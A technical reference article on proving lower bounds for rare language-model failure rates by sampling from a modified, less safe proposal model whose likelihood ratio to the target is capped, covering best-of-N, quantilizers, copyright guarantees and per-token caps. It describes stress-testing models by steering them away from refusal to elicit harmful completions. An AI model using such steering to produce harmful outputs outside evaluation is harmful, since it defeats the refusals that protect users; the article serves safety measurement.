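# Lower bounds on rare failure probabilities from importance sampling with a capped likelihood ratio

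## Why rare failures are hard to measure by ordinary sampling

Importance sampling with a capped likelihood ratio can show that an AI model fails at least a stated fraction of the time, even when failures are too rare to turn up in ordinary tests. The evaluator samples outputs from a modified version of the model that fails more often, and caps how much more likely the modification can make any output. If no output becomes more than 1,000 times as likely, and the modified model fails on half of its outputs, then the original model fails on average at least once in 2,000 outputs. Importance sampling is a standard tool for rare events in other fields. Owen's *Monte Carlo* (2018) gives the failure of an insurance company and electrical blackouts as examples. In 2026 several groups applied importance sampling to language models, nearly always without the cap.

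A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it picks the next token at random according to these probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to many different outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that models that refused harmful requests on a single attempt complied with many of them at least once in 10,000 repetitions.

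Some notation helps from here on. Fix a prompt, and write p(y) for the probability that the target model, meaning the model under test, produces the complete output y. The failure event F is the set of outputs that count as failures. In practice a judge decides which outputs belong to F, and the judge may be a list of forbidden phrases, a trained classifier, another language model or a person. The failure probability μ is the total probability of that set:

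μ = p(F) = Σ p(y), summed over all y in F.

Any value reported for μ is only as accurate as the judge that decides which outputs are failures. The sum that defines μ also has too many terms to compute directly. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that GPT-2 Small, an early and very small language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, can already write about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token sequences. Evaluators therefore have to estimate μ from a sample of outputs.

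Tiny values of μ matter because people use these systems so much. In an example from Angell and colleagues, a model answers a million queries a day and fails on each with probability 10⁻⁶, so it fails once a day on average. The chance of at least one failure is about 63% on a given day (1 minus 0.999999 raised to the millionth power) and more than 99.9% over a week. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If each of a billion users sent one query a day, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ would produce the same daily average. Yang and colleagues focus mainly on agents, language models that run code and operate other software, where a single bad run can delete a production database or make an irreversible payment. Pernice and Aranguri (2026) note in *Predicting rare LLM failures* that a once-in-a-million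 behaviour that testers will seldom see before release is almost certain to reach users afterwards.

### Random outputs and random prompts

Failures can be rare in two ways. A model may fail on a small fraction of its outputs to one prompt, or it may fail on a small fraction of the prompts that people send. The probability μ defined above is for one fixed prompt, so only the output is random.

Earlier work mostly studied random prompts. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a prompt drawn from a specified distribution leads a small model to output a particular token. The model always chose the most likely next token, so only the prompt was random. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same set-up for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The Alignment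 Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* also defines risk over a distribution of inputs. Its example is an engineering assistant that receives project descriptions and must never propose anything that causes large-scale harm. If the descriptions that lead to such a proposal are rare enough, even a sample of billions may include none.

Suppose prompt x arrives with probability D(x) and the model fails on it with probability μ(x). The overall failure probability is Σ D(x)μ(x), summed over prompts. No term is negative, so a lower bound L on μ(x) for one prompt gives a lower bound of D(x)·L on the total. D(x) is very small for most prompts, so this bound is usually weak.

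A failure probability estimated for one prompt also does not carry over to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, gives a harmful answer with probability 5 × 10⁻¹² when asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. For a paraphrase that asked for ways to belittle someone based on gender, they estimated a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻³.

### What plain sampling can show

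The obvious way to measure the failure probability μ is plain (or naive) Monte Carlo: draw n outputs from the target model, count the failures and divide by n. The estimate is correct on average, but an evaluator has to draw about 1/μ outputs to expect a single failure. With μ = 10⁻⁶ and 10,000 outputs, the chance of seeing any failure is about 1%. With the same number of outputs, a model with μ = 10⁻¹⁰ and one with μ = 10⁻²⁰ would almost certainly both give an estimate of zero.

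Estimating μ precisely takes even more samples. With n samples, the standard error of the estimate relative to μ is about 1/√(nμ). Owen calculates that a relative error of 10% therefore requires roughly 100/μ samples, or 10¹¹ when μ is 10⁻⁹. Kim, Gu and colleagues face the same problem with ordinary mistakes in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, where they try to distinguish a model that is right 99.999% of the time from one that is right 99.9% of the time. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) also call direct sampling "highly inefficient" in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*.

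A test with no failures still puts an upper bound on the failure probability μ. The chance of n clean outputs in a row is (1 − μ)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for μ gives about 3/n when n is larger than about 30, so μ is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that observing no cases of a side effect does not show that the drug never causes it.

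Under this rule, an evaluator needs three million clean outputs to conclude that μ is below 10⁻⁶, and three billion for 10⁻⁹. The limit depends only on n, so after 10,000 clean outputs it is 3 × 10⁻⁴ both for a model that never fails and for one that fails on average once in 5,000 outputs, which has about a 14% chance of producing 10,000 clean outputs. Drug safety has the same problem, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can overestimate the frequency of unobserved side effects.

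The Clopper–Pearson interval extends this reasoning to any number of failures. Suppose x of n outputs fail. The lower end of the 95% interval is the value of μ at which the probability of x or more failures is 2.5%. For any smaller μ, that probability is below 2.5%. The upper end is the value of μ at which the probability of x or fewer failures is 2.5%. For 10,000 outputs, the intervals are as follows.

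| Failures in 10,000 outputs | Simple estimate | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻³ |

With no failures in n samples, the upper end of the 95% interval is 3.7/n. The rule of three gives 3/n because it puts the whole 5% error on one side, while the interval allows 2.5% on each side. With one failure, the lower end is above zero, but the upper end is more than 200 times the lower. This gap looks small in absolute terms, which is why McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, measure the margin of error relative to the probability itself.

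The interval is exact, meaning that it contains the true value in at least 95% of repeated experiments, whatever μ and n are. However, it tends to be wider than necessary, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) notes. The more familiar interval, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, relies on a normal approximation that is inaccurate here. With no observed failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width at μ = 0. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same objection to using this interval for small language-model evaluations, where a model may well get every question right or every question wrong.

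Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, applied the Clopper–Pearson interval to fixed prompts, including requests for the ingredients of nitroglycerin and for ways to rob a bank. Their budget was 1,000 generated tokens per test, enough for between ten and a hundred complete outputs. In every test they reported at this budget, plain sampling found no failure, so the lower end of the interval was zero, and the upper end lay between 0.038 and 0.284. A larger budget would have reduced the upper end, but the lower end stays at zero until sampling finds a failure, however large the budget.

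### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gets around the shortage of failures by drawing from a different distribution, the proposal q, under which failures are more common. For a language model the proposal is usually an altered copy of the target model, for instance one whose internal activations the evaluator has shifted away from refusal. The evaluator then corrects for the switch by giving each output y the importance weight

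w(y) = p(y)/q(y).

The inverse, q(y)/p(y), is the likelihood ratio that a cap would limit. An output that the proposal makes a thousand times likelier has weight 1/1,000. To compute weights, the evaluator needs the probability of each sampled output under both models, and so needs access to their token probabilities. From outputs y₁, …, yₙ drawn from q, the estimate of μ is the sum of the weights of the failures, divided by the total number of outputs:

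μ̂ = (1/n) Σ w(yᵢ)·1[yᵢ ∈ F],

where 1[yᵢ ∈ F] equals 1 if yᵢ is a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment is μ. Each term has the expected value

Σ q(y)·(p(y)/q(y))·1[y ∈ F], summed over all y with q(y) > 0,

= Σ p(y), summed over all y in F, = μ.

The second line holds only if the proposal q gives some probability to every failure the target model can produce. If q(y) is zero for some of them, the estimate is too low on average.

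Suppose each output is either a failure or a success, and the target model fails with probability 10⁻⁶ while the proposal fails with probability 0.1. Each failure sampled from the proposal then has weight 10⁻⁶/0.1 = 10⁻⁵. Among 1,000 outputs from the proposal, the evaluator can expect about 100 failures, which would give an estimate of 100 × 10⁻⁵/1,000 = 10⁻⁶, the target model's true failure probability. The relative standard error is about 9.5%. Ordinary sampling from the target model would need about 110 million outputs to reach the same relative error.

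The proposal may not raise the probability of every kind of failure equally. In a variant of the example, the target model can fail in two ways, A and B, each with probability 5 × 10⁻⁷. The proposal produces A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 10⁻⁹. In nearly every experiment with 1,000 outputs, B never appears and the estimate is close to 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the true value. In about one experiment in a million, B appears with a weight of 500, and the estimate jumps to 0.5. The estimator is unbiased, because the average over all experiments is 10⁻⁶, but almost no single experiment gives a result near the true value. Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage.

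Owen describes a milder example from project planning, which estimates the probability that a software project with ten steps of random duration takes more than 70 days. A first proposal made every step four times as long on average, and one of the 10,000 samples carried 43% of the total weight. Lengthening only the four steps that determine the finishing date worked much better. With 200,000 samples, it estimated the probability at 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of about 1%, and its variance was roughly 1,200 times smaller than that of plain sampling.

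### What a lower bound is good for

The estimate of 0.5 in the example above is 500,000 times too high, so an importance-sampling estimate cannot by itself serve as a lower bound on μ. A lower confidence bound can be used instead, because it is computed from the samples to lie below μ with at least a stated probability, such as 95%.

A lower bound shows that a failure is at least that common. If the bound is 10⁻⁵ and a service receives the prompt a million times a day, its operator should expect an average of at least ten failures a day, which may be reason to repair the model or assign people to check its output. Nazeri and colleagues suggest that developers can also train the model against the failing outputs the evaluator finds.

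Ranking two models by failure probability requires a lower bound for one and an upper bound for the other. Two lower bounds are not enough, because the higher one may only reflect a better proposal distribution. Suppose model A has a lower bound of 10⁻⁴ on some prompt, and model B has produced 100,000 outputs on the same prompt without a failure, which puts its upper bound at 3 × 10⁻⁵. If each bound holds with 95% confidence, we can conclude with at least 90% confidence that model A fails more often on that prompt.

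No lower bound can show that a model is safe. Zero is a valid lower bound for every model, and a very small value may mean that failures are rare, that the evaluator drew too few samples, or that the proposal missed most of the ways the model fails. A claim of safety needs an upper bound, which requires either plain sampling, with a bound of about 3/n, or stronger assumptions. Parulekar and Liu note that an underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate causes false alarms and misdirects auditors. They conclude that auditors of catastrophic risk may prefer methods that err on the high side. A lower bound errs on the low side by design, so it suits an evaluator who wants to prove that a problem exists.

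## How a limit on the likelihood ratio guarantees a lower bound

In the earlier example with failures A and B, a single appearance of B made the importance-sampling estimate far too high. With a cap on the likelihood ratio q(y)/p(y), the evaluator doesn't need weights and can instead divide the proposal's observed failure rate by the cap.

### The cap inequality

Suppose that no complete output is more than c times as likely under the proposal as under the target model:

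q(y) ≤ c·p(y) for every output y.

Now add up both sides over all outputs in the failure event F. The left side becomes q(F), the probability that the proposal fails. The right side becomes c·p(F), which is c·μ. Therefore

q(F) ≤ c·μ, or equivalently μ ≥ q(F)/c.

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proves the same inequality by the same summation and applies it to copyright.

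The proof uses no property of F, so the same cap works for any definition of failure. The bound also holds if the proposal never produces some failures, because an output with q(y) = 0 satisfies the condition whatever p(y) is. Missing these failures only makes q(F) smaller and the bound weaker. But the condition fails if the proposal can produce an output that has zero probability under the target model. Many systems create such outputs by discarding the least likely tokens before each random choice. If the target model runs with such a filter, the proposal must never choose a token that the filter would have removed.

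If the likelihood ratio is at most c, every importance weight is at least 1/c, and the evaluator counts each failure at this minimum. In the example with A and B, the proposal makes A 200,000 times as likely (0.1 against 5 × 10⁻⁷) and makes no other output more likely, so c = 200,000. About 100 failures in 1,000 outputs then give an estimate of 0.1/200,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁷, half of the true μ. If B appears, it also counts for 1/200,000, which raises the estimate by about 1%.

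### A worked example

Take a cap of c = 1,000. The evaluator draws 1,000 outputs from the proposal, and the judge marks 50 of them as failures. The observed failure rate of 5% might be a little lucky, so the evaluator first needs a lower limit on q(F). The one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, which puts the whole 5% error at the lower end, is about 0.039. Dividing by the cap gives

μ ≥ 0.039/1,000 = 3.9 × 10⁻⁵, with 95% confidence.

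The target model therefore fails at least once in about 26,000 outputs on average. If μ were exactly 3.9 × 10⁻⁵, then 1,000 outputs drawn directly from the target model would have a 4% chance of containing any failure.

The only sampling error in this calculation is in the count of 50. The cap has to hold by construction, because it cannot be established from samples. Even if the largest ratio among 1,000 sampled outputs is 800, an unsampled output could have a ratio of a million.

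A cap that fails on a few outputs still leaves a usable bound, by a derivation made for this reference. Let e be the total amount by which the proposal exceeds its limit:

e = Σ max(q(y) − c·p(y), 0), summed over all outputs y.

Each q(y) is at most c·p(y) plus the excess at y, so summing over F gives q(F) ≤ c·μ + e, and therefore μ ≥ (q(F) − e)/c. In the worked example, an excess of 0.01 would lower the bound from 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, and an excess of 0.039 would reduce it to zero. An evaluator who can compute importance weights can estimate e by averaging max(1 − c·w(y), 0) over the proposal's samples. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses the same quantity, under the name E_M-divergence, to measure how much one language model differs from another.

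### The price of the cap

The inequality q(F) ≤ c·μ also limits the evaluator, because a capped proposal can fail at most c times as often as the target model. If μ is 10⁻⁹ and c is 1,000, even the best proposal fails at most once per million outputs on average, so 1,000 samples will almost certainly contain no failure.

The resulting detection limit is another derivation made for this reference. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in n samples, the evaluator needs q(F) to be about 3/n, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. Since q(F) is at most c·μ, this requires

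μ ≥ 3/(c·n), approximately.

With c = 1,000 and n = 1,000, the limit is 3 × 10⁻⁶. Plain sampling would need a million outputs to reach the same limit. In general, n samples from a capped proposal contain, on average, no more failures than c·n samples from the target model.

A larger cap c lowers the detection limit, but it also lowers the highest value the bound can take. Because q(F) cannot exceed 1, the bound q(F)/c cannot exceed 1/c.

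| Cap c | Smallest μ that 1,000 samples can detect | Highest possible lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain sampling) | 3 × 10⁻³ | 1 |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ |
| 1,000,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ |

With a cap of a million, an evaluator could show that a model fails at least once in a million outputs, but could never show that it fails once in a thousand, even if it does. The cap should therefore roughly suit the size of μ, which the evaluator does not know in advance.

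Detecting a failure is also easier than getting a good bound from it. One failure in 1,000 samples puts the 95% lower limit on q(F) at 5.1 × 10⁻⁵. With c = 1,000, this gives μ ≥ 5.1 × 10⁻⁸, which is nearly 60 times smaller than the detection limit. After ten failures, the lower limit on q(F) is just over half the observed rate.

How close q(F)/c comes to μ depends on how evenly the proposal raises the failures. Write R for the average likelihood ratio among the target model's own failures, where each failure counts in proportion to p(y). Then q(F) = R·μ, and the bound equals

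q(F)/c = μ·(R/c).

The bound equals μ if every failure has the maximum likelihood ratio, c. If the proposal makes half of the failures (by probability) 1,000 times as likely and never produces the other half, then R is 500, and a cap of 1,000 gives a bound of half of μ. If it makes every failure only ten times as likely, the same cap gives a bound of 1% of μ. Yang and colleagues want a proposal that makes every failure more likely by a similar factor, to keep their importance weights stable. Such a proposal would also make the capped bound tight if the cap is close to that factor.

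The ideal proposal is the target model restricted to its failures, p(y|F), which equals p(y)/μ for outputs in F and zero elsewhere. Its failure rate is 1, and every failure has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1/μ. The smallest cap it satisfies is therefore 1/μ, which gives a bound of 1/(1/μ) = μ. Kim and colleagues note that a proposal of this form also minimises the variance of ordinary importance sampling. However, the evaluator would already have to know μ and F to construct it, and Angell and colleagues call sampling from it "generally intractable".

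The bound can equal μ even when the cap is small. For any c below 1/μ, a hypothetical proposal could make every failure exactly c times as likely and make all other outputs less likely to compensate. It would fail with probability q(F) = c·μ, so the bound q(F)/c would equal μ. With a smaller c, failures would be rarer under the proposal, and the evaluator would need more samples to measure q(F) well.

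### Three kinds of capping

The word "capping" can refer to three different operations, and only one of them gives the bound above.

| What the evaluator limits | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The likelihood ratio q(y)/p(y), to at most c | μ ≥ q(F)/c |
| The importance weight p(y)/q(y), to at most C | μ ≤ C·q(F), and the estimate has a variance of at most C·μ/n |
| Large weights inside the estimator, which the evaluator cuts to a threshold T | The estimate is too low on average, or at best correct |

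The weight ceiling C in the second row gives an upper bound on μ, whereas the cap gives a lower bound. If p(y) ≤ C·q(y) for every output y, summing over F gives μ ≤ C·q(F). This bound is rarely useful when the proposal fails often. For example, with C = 10 and q(F) = 0.05, the upper bound is 0.5.

The ceiling is more useful for controlling the variance. The expected square of one sampled output's contribution to the sum of weights is Σ q(y)·w(y)² over F, which equals Σ p(y)·w(y) and so is at most C·μ. Dividing by n gives the limit in the table. Plain sampling has a variance of about μ/n, and C is at least 1 because the probabilities under p and q both add up to 1. The ceiling alone therefore guarantees only that the variance of importance sampling will not be much more than C times that of plain sampling. Any gain in precision has to come from a good proposal.

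Mixing some of the target model into the proposal is a simple way to get such a ceiling. With probability ε the evaluator samples from the target model, and otherwise from some other distribution r that fails more often. The mixture is

q(y) = ε·p(y) + (1 − ε)·r(y) ≥ ε·p(y),

and therefore p(y)/q(y) ≤ 1/ε. Kim and colleagues, who sample versions of a maths problem rather than outputs, call this defensive sampling. They tried shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which limit the weights to 10, 3.3 and 2. The savings over plain sampling were mostly similar for all three, although the largest fell from 156-fold to 85-fold when the share rose from 0.1 to 0.3.

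In the example with A and B, a share of 10% would reduce the weight of B from 500 to about 9.8. If B appeared in an experiment, the estimate would then be about 0.01 instead of 0.5, still 10,000 times too high. Mixing also barely limits q(y)/p(y). If r makes some output a million times as likely as the target model does, a mixture with ε = 0.1 still makes it about 900,000 times as likely.

The third operation keeps the proposal unchanged but replaces any weight above the threshold T with T. The average of the estimate becomes Σ min(p(y), T·q(y)) over F. No term in this sum exceeds p(y), so the average cannot exceed μ. With T = 10⁻⁵ in the example, A keeps its full weight of 5 × 10⁻⁶, B contributes almost nothing, and the estimate settles near 5 × 10⁻⁷. Lower confidence bounds that use exact weights rely on this downward bias and need no cap on q(y)/p(y).

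### Best-of-N sampling

The simplest capped proposal is best-of-N sampling, which doesn't require altering the model. A program draws N outputs from the model, scores each, and keeps the highest-scoring one. (The method is usually written best-of-n, but here n is the number of samples from the proposal.) Developers normally use a score that rewards good answers, but an evaluator would use one that is high for likely failures, such as the output of a classifier for harmful text that takes little compute.

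Best-of-N can keep an output y only if one of the N draws produced it. The chance of that is at most N·p(y), so the likelihood ratio is at most N. This bound holds for any rule that picks one of the N draws, even if the score is bad.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability for the case in which no two outputs have the same score. Let G(y) be the probability that a random output from the target model scores no higher than y, and G⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of N draws scores no higher than y only if all N draws do, so

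q(y) = G(y)ᴺ − G⁻(y)ᴺ.

The difference G(y) − G⁻(y) is p(y). Factoring p(y) out of q(y) leaves a sum of N terms, each at most 1, so again q(y) ≤ N·p(y). *BOND* (2024) derives a similar formula that allows for ties.

The ratio can stay far below N. Beirami and colleagues consider a model with two equally likely outputs. The preferred output starts with a probability of one half, so it can become at most twice as likely, however large N is. Rarer outputs can have higher ratios. With N = 1,000, no ties and very many possible outputs, about half of the outputs that the program keeps have a ratio above 500.

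An evaluator can get the numbers in the worked example this way. Each of the 1,000 samples is the highest-scoring output in a fresh group of 1,000, and the judge examines only these winners. If the score always ranks failures first, the winner is a failure whenever its group contains one, so q(F) = 1 − (1 − μ)ᴺ. For μ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ this is 0.049, or about 49 failures in 1,000 samples. A score unrelated to failure would leave q(F) at μ, and the evaluator would probably see no failures. The bound is still valid when the score is poor, but it is weaker.

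Best-of-N needs no token probabilities, so it also works for a model that the evaluator can reach only through a paid interface. Its drawback is that the 1,000 samples above require a million outputs from the target model, exactly as many as plain sampling needs for the same detection limit. However, it reduces calls to the judge from a million to 1,000, which is worthwhile when the judge is a human expert or an expensive model and the score takes little compute.

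Sriraman and Block show why it is hard to avoid generating this much text. In the worst case, a method that can only draw outputs from a reference model and score them needs roughly M draws, up to logarithmic factors, to match the results of a policy whose likelihood ratio reaches M. To generate less text, the evaluator needs another kind of access to the model, such as its token probabilities or internal activations.

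Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that lets the number of draws and the cap be set separately. The program draws N outputs and returns a random one from the top N/M of them, rounded up. The likelihood ratio is at most M, since any draw has at most an M/N chance of selection. With 1,000 draws and a random choice from the top ten, the cap is 100. They wanted to stop best-of-N from picking outputs whose scores are too high, which happens more often as N grows. An evaluator with an unreliable failure score might prefer the variant for the same reason.

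Some evaluators may want the actual likelihood ratio of a best-of-N output rather than the limit N. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) points out that samples from the reference model are enough to estimate this ratio, because it depends only on how often other outputs score lower or the same. With a finite number of samples, the estimate is generally biased, so it does not give the same guarantee as the limit.

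### Earlier uses in AI safety and copyright

Researchers had already used the cap inequality to show that if a system rarely does harm, a modified version cannot do harm much more often. An evaluator of rare failures instead uses it to show that if a modified model fails often, the original must fail sometimes.

Jessica Taylor used the inequality for quantilizers, which she presented at a 2016 workshop while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). She wanted an alternative to AI systems that always choose the action with the highest expected utility, since such a system may find a harmful action that its designers forgot to penalise. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as those a human would be likely to take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports her main guarantee: a quantilizer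 that picks from the top 10% has at most ten times the expected cost of the base distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% has at most 100 times.

Restricting a distribution to its top 10% makes each remaining action ten times as likely, so the expected cost can be at most ten times as high. This holds for any cost function that is never negative, even if the designers don't know what it is. *quantilal control for finite mdps* formally assumes an unknown cost whose average under the base distribution is at most 1. If the cost is 1 for failures and 0 for everything else, the guarantee becomes q(F) ≤ c·μ.

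Taylor also showed that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this kind of cost guarantee. If the utility is a failure score, no proposal with a cap of c has a higher expected score than one that samples from the top 1/c of the target model's outputs. Sriraman and Block's variant of best-of-N approximates this proposal.

MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The cap inequality suggests that one reason is that the caps on successive actions multiply. An agent that picks ten actions in a row, each from its top 10%, can make a particular sequence 10¹⁰ times as likely. Per-token caps on a language model multiply in the same way.

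Vyas and colleagues apply the inequality to copyright. They compare a language model with a "safe" model whose training data did not include a particular copyrighted work. The first model is k-near access-free if, on every prompt and for every such work, its divergence from the safe model is at most k. One divergence they use is the max divergence, the base-2 logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio, so a limit of k caps the ratio at 2ᵏ. If the safe model would reproduce a passage by accident with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and k is 20, the first model reproduces it with probability at most 2⁻⁸⁰.

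This guarantee is relative to the safe model. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a prompt containing the copyrighted text and an instruction to print it. Both models will probably comply, which is acceptable under the definition. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still enable verbatim copying. The guarantee applies to a single prompt that does not depend on the training data, and does not extend to a user who sends many prompts.

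Using the inequality for safety also requires a reason to believe the original distribution is safe. Vyas and colleagues argue that a model without access to a long text is exponentially unlikely to reproduce it, and Taylor's guarantee assumes that the base distribution has a low average cost. A lower bound on μ requires no such assumption, because the evaluator can measure q(F) by sampling from the proposal.

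In both uses, a smaller cap gives a stronger guarantee. One standard way to build a near access-free model is to train two models on separate parts of the data, take the smaller of their two probabilities for each output, and rescale these so that they add up to 1. If the smaller probabilities add up to Z before rescaling, no output becomes more than 1/Z times as likely as under either model. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) shows that this factor can grow quickly. In its example with ten possible outputs, one model gives each a probability of 0.1, while the other has memorised one of them and gives it 0.91. Z is then 0.19, so the guarantee allows a factor of 5.3. In the paper's tests on fine-tuned language models, the 99th percentile of the max divergence was 11.6 in natural-logarithm units, which corresponds to a factor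 of about 110,000 for a single token.

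## Applying the cap to text generated one token at a time

Best-of-N generates N complete outputs for every one it keeps. An evaluator who can read token probabilities can instead apply a cap at each token as the proposal generates text, so each sample requires only one output. A reader of Pernice and Aranguri's post suggested this in an online comment in May 2026. The reader had first thought of the method as a way to control an untrusted model.

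The scheme runs the target model p alongside a less safe model u, such as a copy of the target that no longer refuses harmful requests. At each token, the evaluator cuts u's probability wherever it exceeds a times the target's, and moves the excess to other tokens. With a = 2, a token that has probability 0.001 under the target can have at most 0.002 under the proposal, however high its probability under u. The evaluator samples a token from the proposal and adds it to the text, which both models then use to compute their next probabilities. If the two models are the same size, this takes about twice the computation of running one.

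Pernice and Aranguri instead interpolate between the two models' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. According to the comment, u could then raise one token's logit so far that the target no longer has any influence. Under a cap, that token's probability could increase by at most a factor of a.

### Where the excess goes

The comment leaves the redistribution open. Any choice that keeps every token within its limit preserves the cap, but the evaluator would like the proposal to stay close to u, because u fails often. Write p(v), u(v) and q(v) for the probabilities of the next token v, given the text so far. A natural rule is

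q(v) = min(a·p(v), λ·u(v)),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Such a number exists whenever a is at least 1 and u gives every token some probability, since the total then rises from 0 towards a as λ grows.

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) had already stated this rule for copyright protection. It uses a "safe" model in place of the target and a "risky" model, which may have memorised protected books, in place of u. It proves that no other distribution within the cap has a smaller max divergence from the risky model, and it finds λ by bisection.

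The rule is also the closest to u in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, by a proof made for this reference. The KL divergence of r from u is the average of ln(r(v)/u(v)) over tokens drawn from r. Let r be any distribution that respects the cap. Splitting the logarithm gives

KL(r‖u) = KL(r‖q) + Σ r(v)·ln(q(v)/u(v)).

Tokens below their limit have q(v)/u(v) = λ, and tokens at their limit have a ratio of at most λ. Since r cannot give a token at its limit more probability than q does, it can differ from q only by moving probability away from these tokens or by rearranging it among the others. Neither change lowers the last sum, so it is at least its value for r = q, which is KL(q‖u). Therefore

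KL(r‖u) ≥ KL(r‖q) + KL(q‖u),

and r is strictly further from u than q is, unless the two are the same.

Here is the rule for a vocabulary of four tokens, with a = 2. The value of λ turns out to be 8.

| Token | Target p | Less safe model u | Limit 2p | 8u | Proposal q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.20 | 0.018 | 1.60 | 0.018 |
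| 4 | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.002 | 4.80 | 0.002 |

Cutting tokens 3 and 4 to their limits frees 0.78 of probability. Token 2 takes 0.08 of this, which brings it to its own limit, and token 1 takes the other 0.70. The proposal is then much closer to the target than to u. If token 4 begins a harmful answer, u gives it a probability of 60% and the proposal gives it 0.2%.

Rescaling the cut probabilities to sum to 1 would break the cap. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) cut an optimised policy at β times a safe one and then divide by the total, ψ. In the example, ψ is 0.22 and the result is about (0.45, 0.45, 0.082, 0.009), which makes tokens 3 and 4 nine times as likely as under the target. We calculated for this reference that rescaling can raise the cap from β to as much as β/ψ. Prinster and colleagues do not need β to be the cap, because they choose β by checking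 the resulting policy's estimated risk on data. An evaluator who divides q(F) by the cap would have to use the larger number.

### Why token caps multiply

A language model's probability for a complete output is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, each given the text before it. The likelihood ratio of the output is therefore also a product, with one factor per token. If each factor is at most a, an output of T tokens (T counts tokens from here on) has a likelihood ratio of at most

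c = aᵀ.

With a = 2 and 100 tokens, c is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Even if every sample from the proposal were a failure, the lower bound q(F)/c on μ would be only about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

The same growth weakens copyright guarantees. The main method of He et al. limits the KL divergence at each token, so the total allowed grows with the length of the output. Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, examined their setting of 3 nats per token (a nat is a unit of natural logarithm). Over 200 tokens this allows 600 nats, or a factor of about 10²⁶⁰. The safe model's probability of writing a typical protected passage of 64 tokens was about 10⁻⁸⁹, so a limit this loose does not rule out copying it. The same was true of all 758 passages tested.

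An evaluator could keep c at 1,000 over 100 tokens by lowering the per-token limit a to 1.0715, so that no token becomes more than about 7% more likely. This gives a valid cap, but it leaves most of the allowed factor of 1,000 unused when a failure depends on a single token.

Suppose the target has probability 10⁻⁶ of starting its answer to a harmful request with "Sure". The failures are exactly the outputs that start this way, so μ is also 10⁻⁶. The less safe model nearly always starts with "Sure". For outputs of 100 tokens, three ways of setting the caps give these results.

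| Token caps | Cap c for the output | q(F) | Bound q(F)/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 at every token | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| 1.0715 at every token | 1,000 | 1.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.07 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 at the first token, then 1 | 1,000 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |

The first token settles the outcome, so changing the probabilities of later tokens uses up the cap without producing more failures. If the whole factor of 1,000 goes to the first token, the bound equals μ, and about 3,000 samples give a 95% chance of seeing a failure, compared with three million for plain sampling.

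### A budget for the whole output

The remedy is to fix c for the complete output and let the evaluator decide where to spend it. The proposal starts with a budget b equal to c and repeats the following steps:

1. Choose a token cap a between 1 and b, using only the text so far.
2. Sample a token v from min(a·p, λ·u).
3. Divide b either by a or by the realised ratio q(v)/p(v), the factor by which the sampled token actually became more likely.

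If the budget reaches 1, it is spent, and the only cap left is a = 1. The proposal then can't give any token a higher probability than the target model does. Since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, they must be equal, so the proposal automatically returns to the target model.

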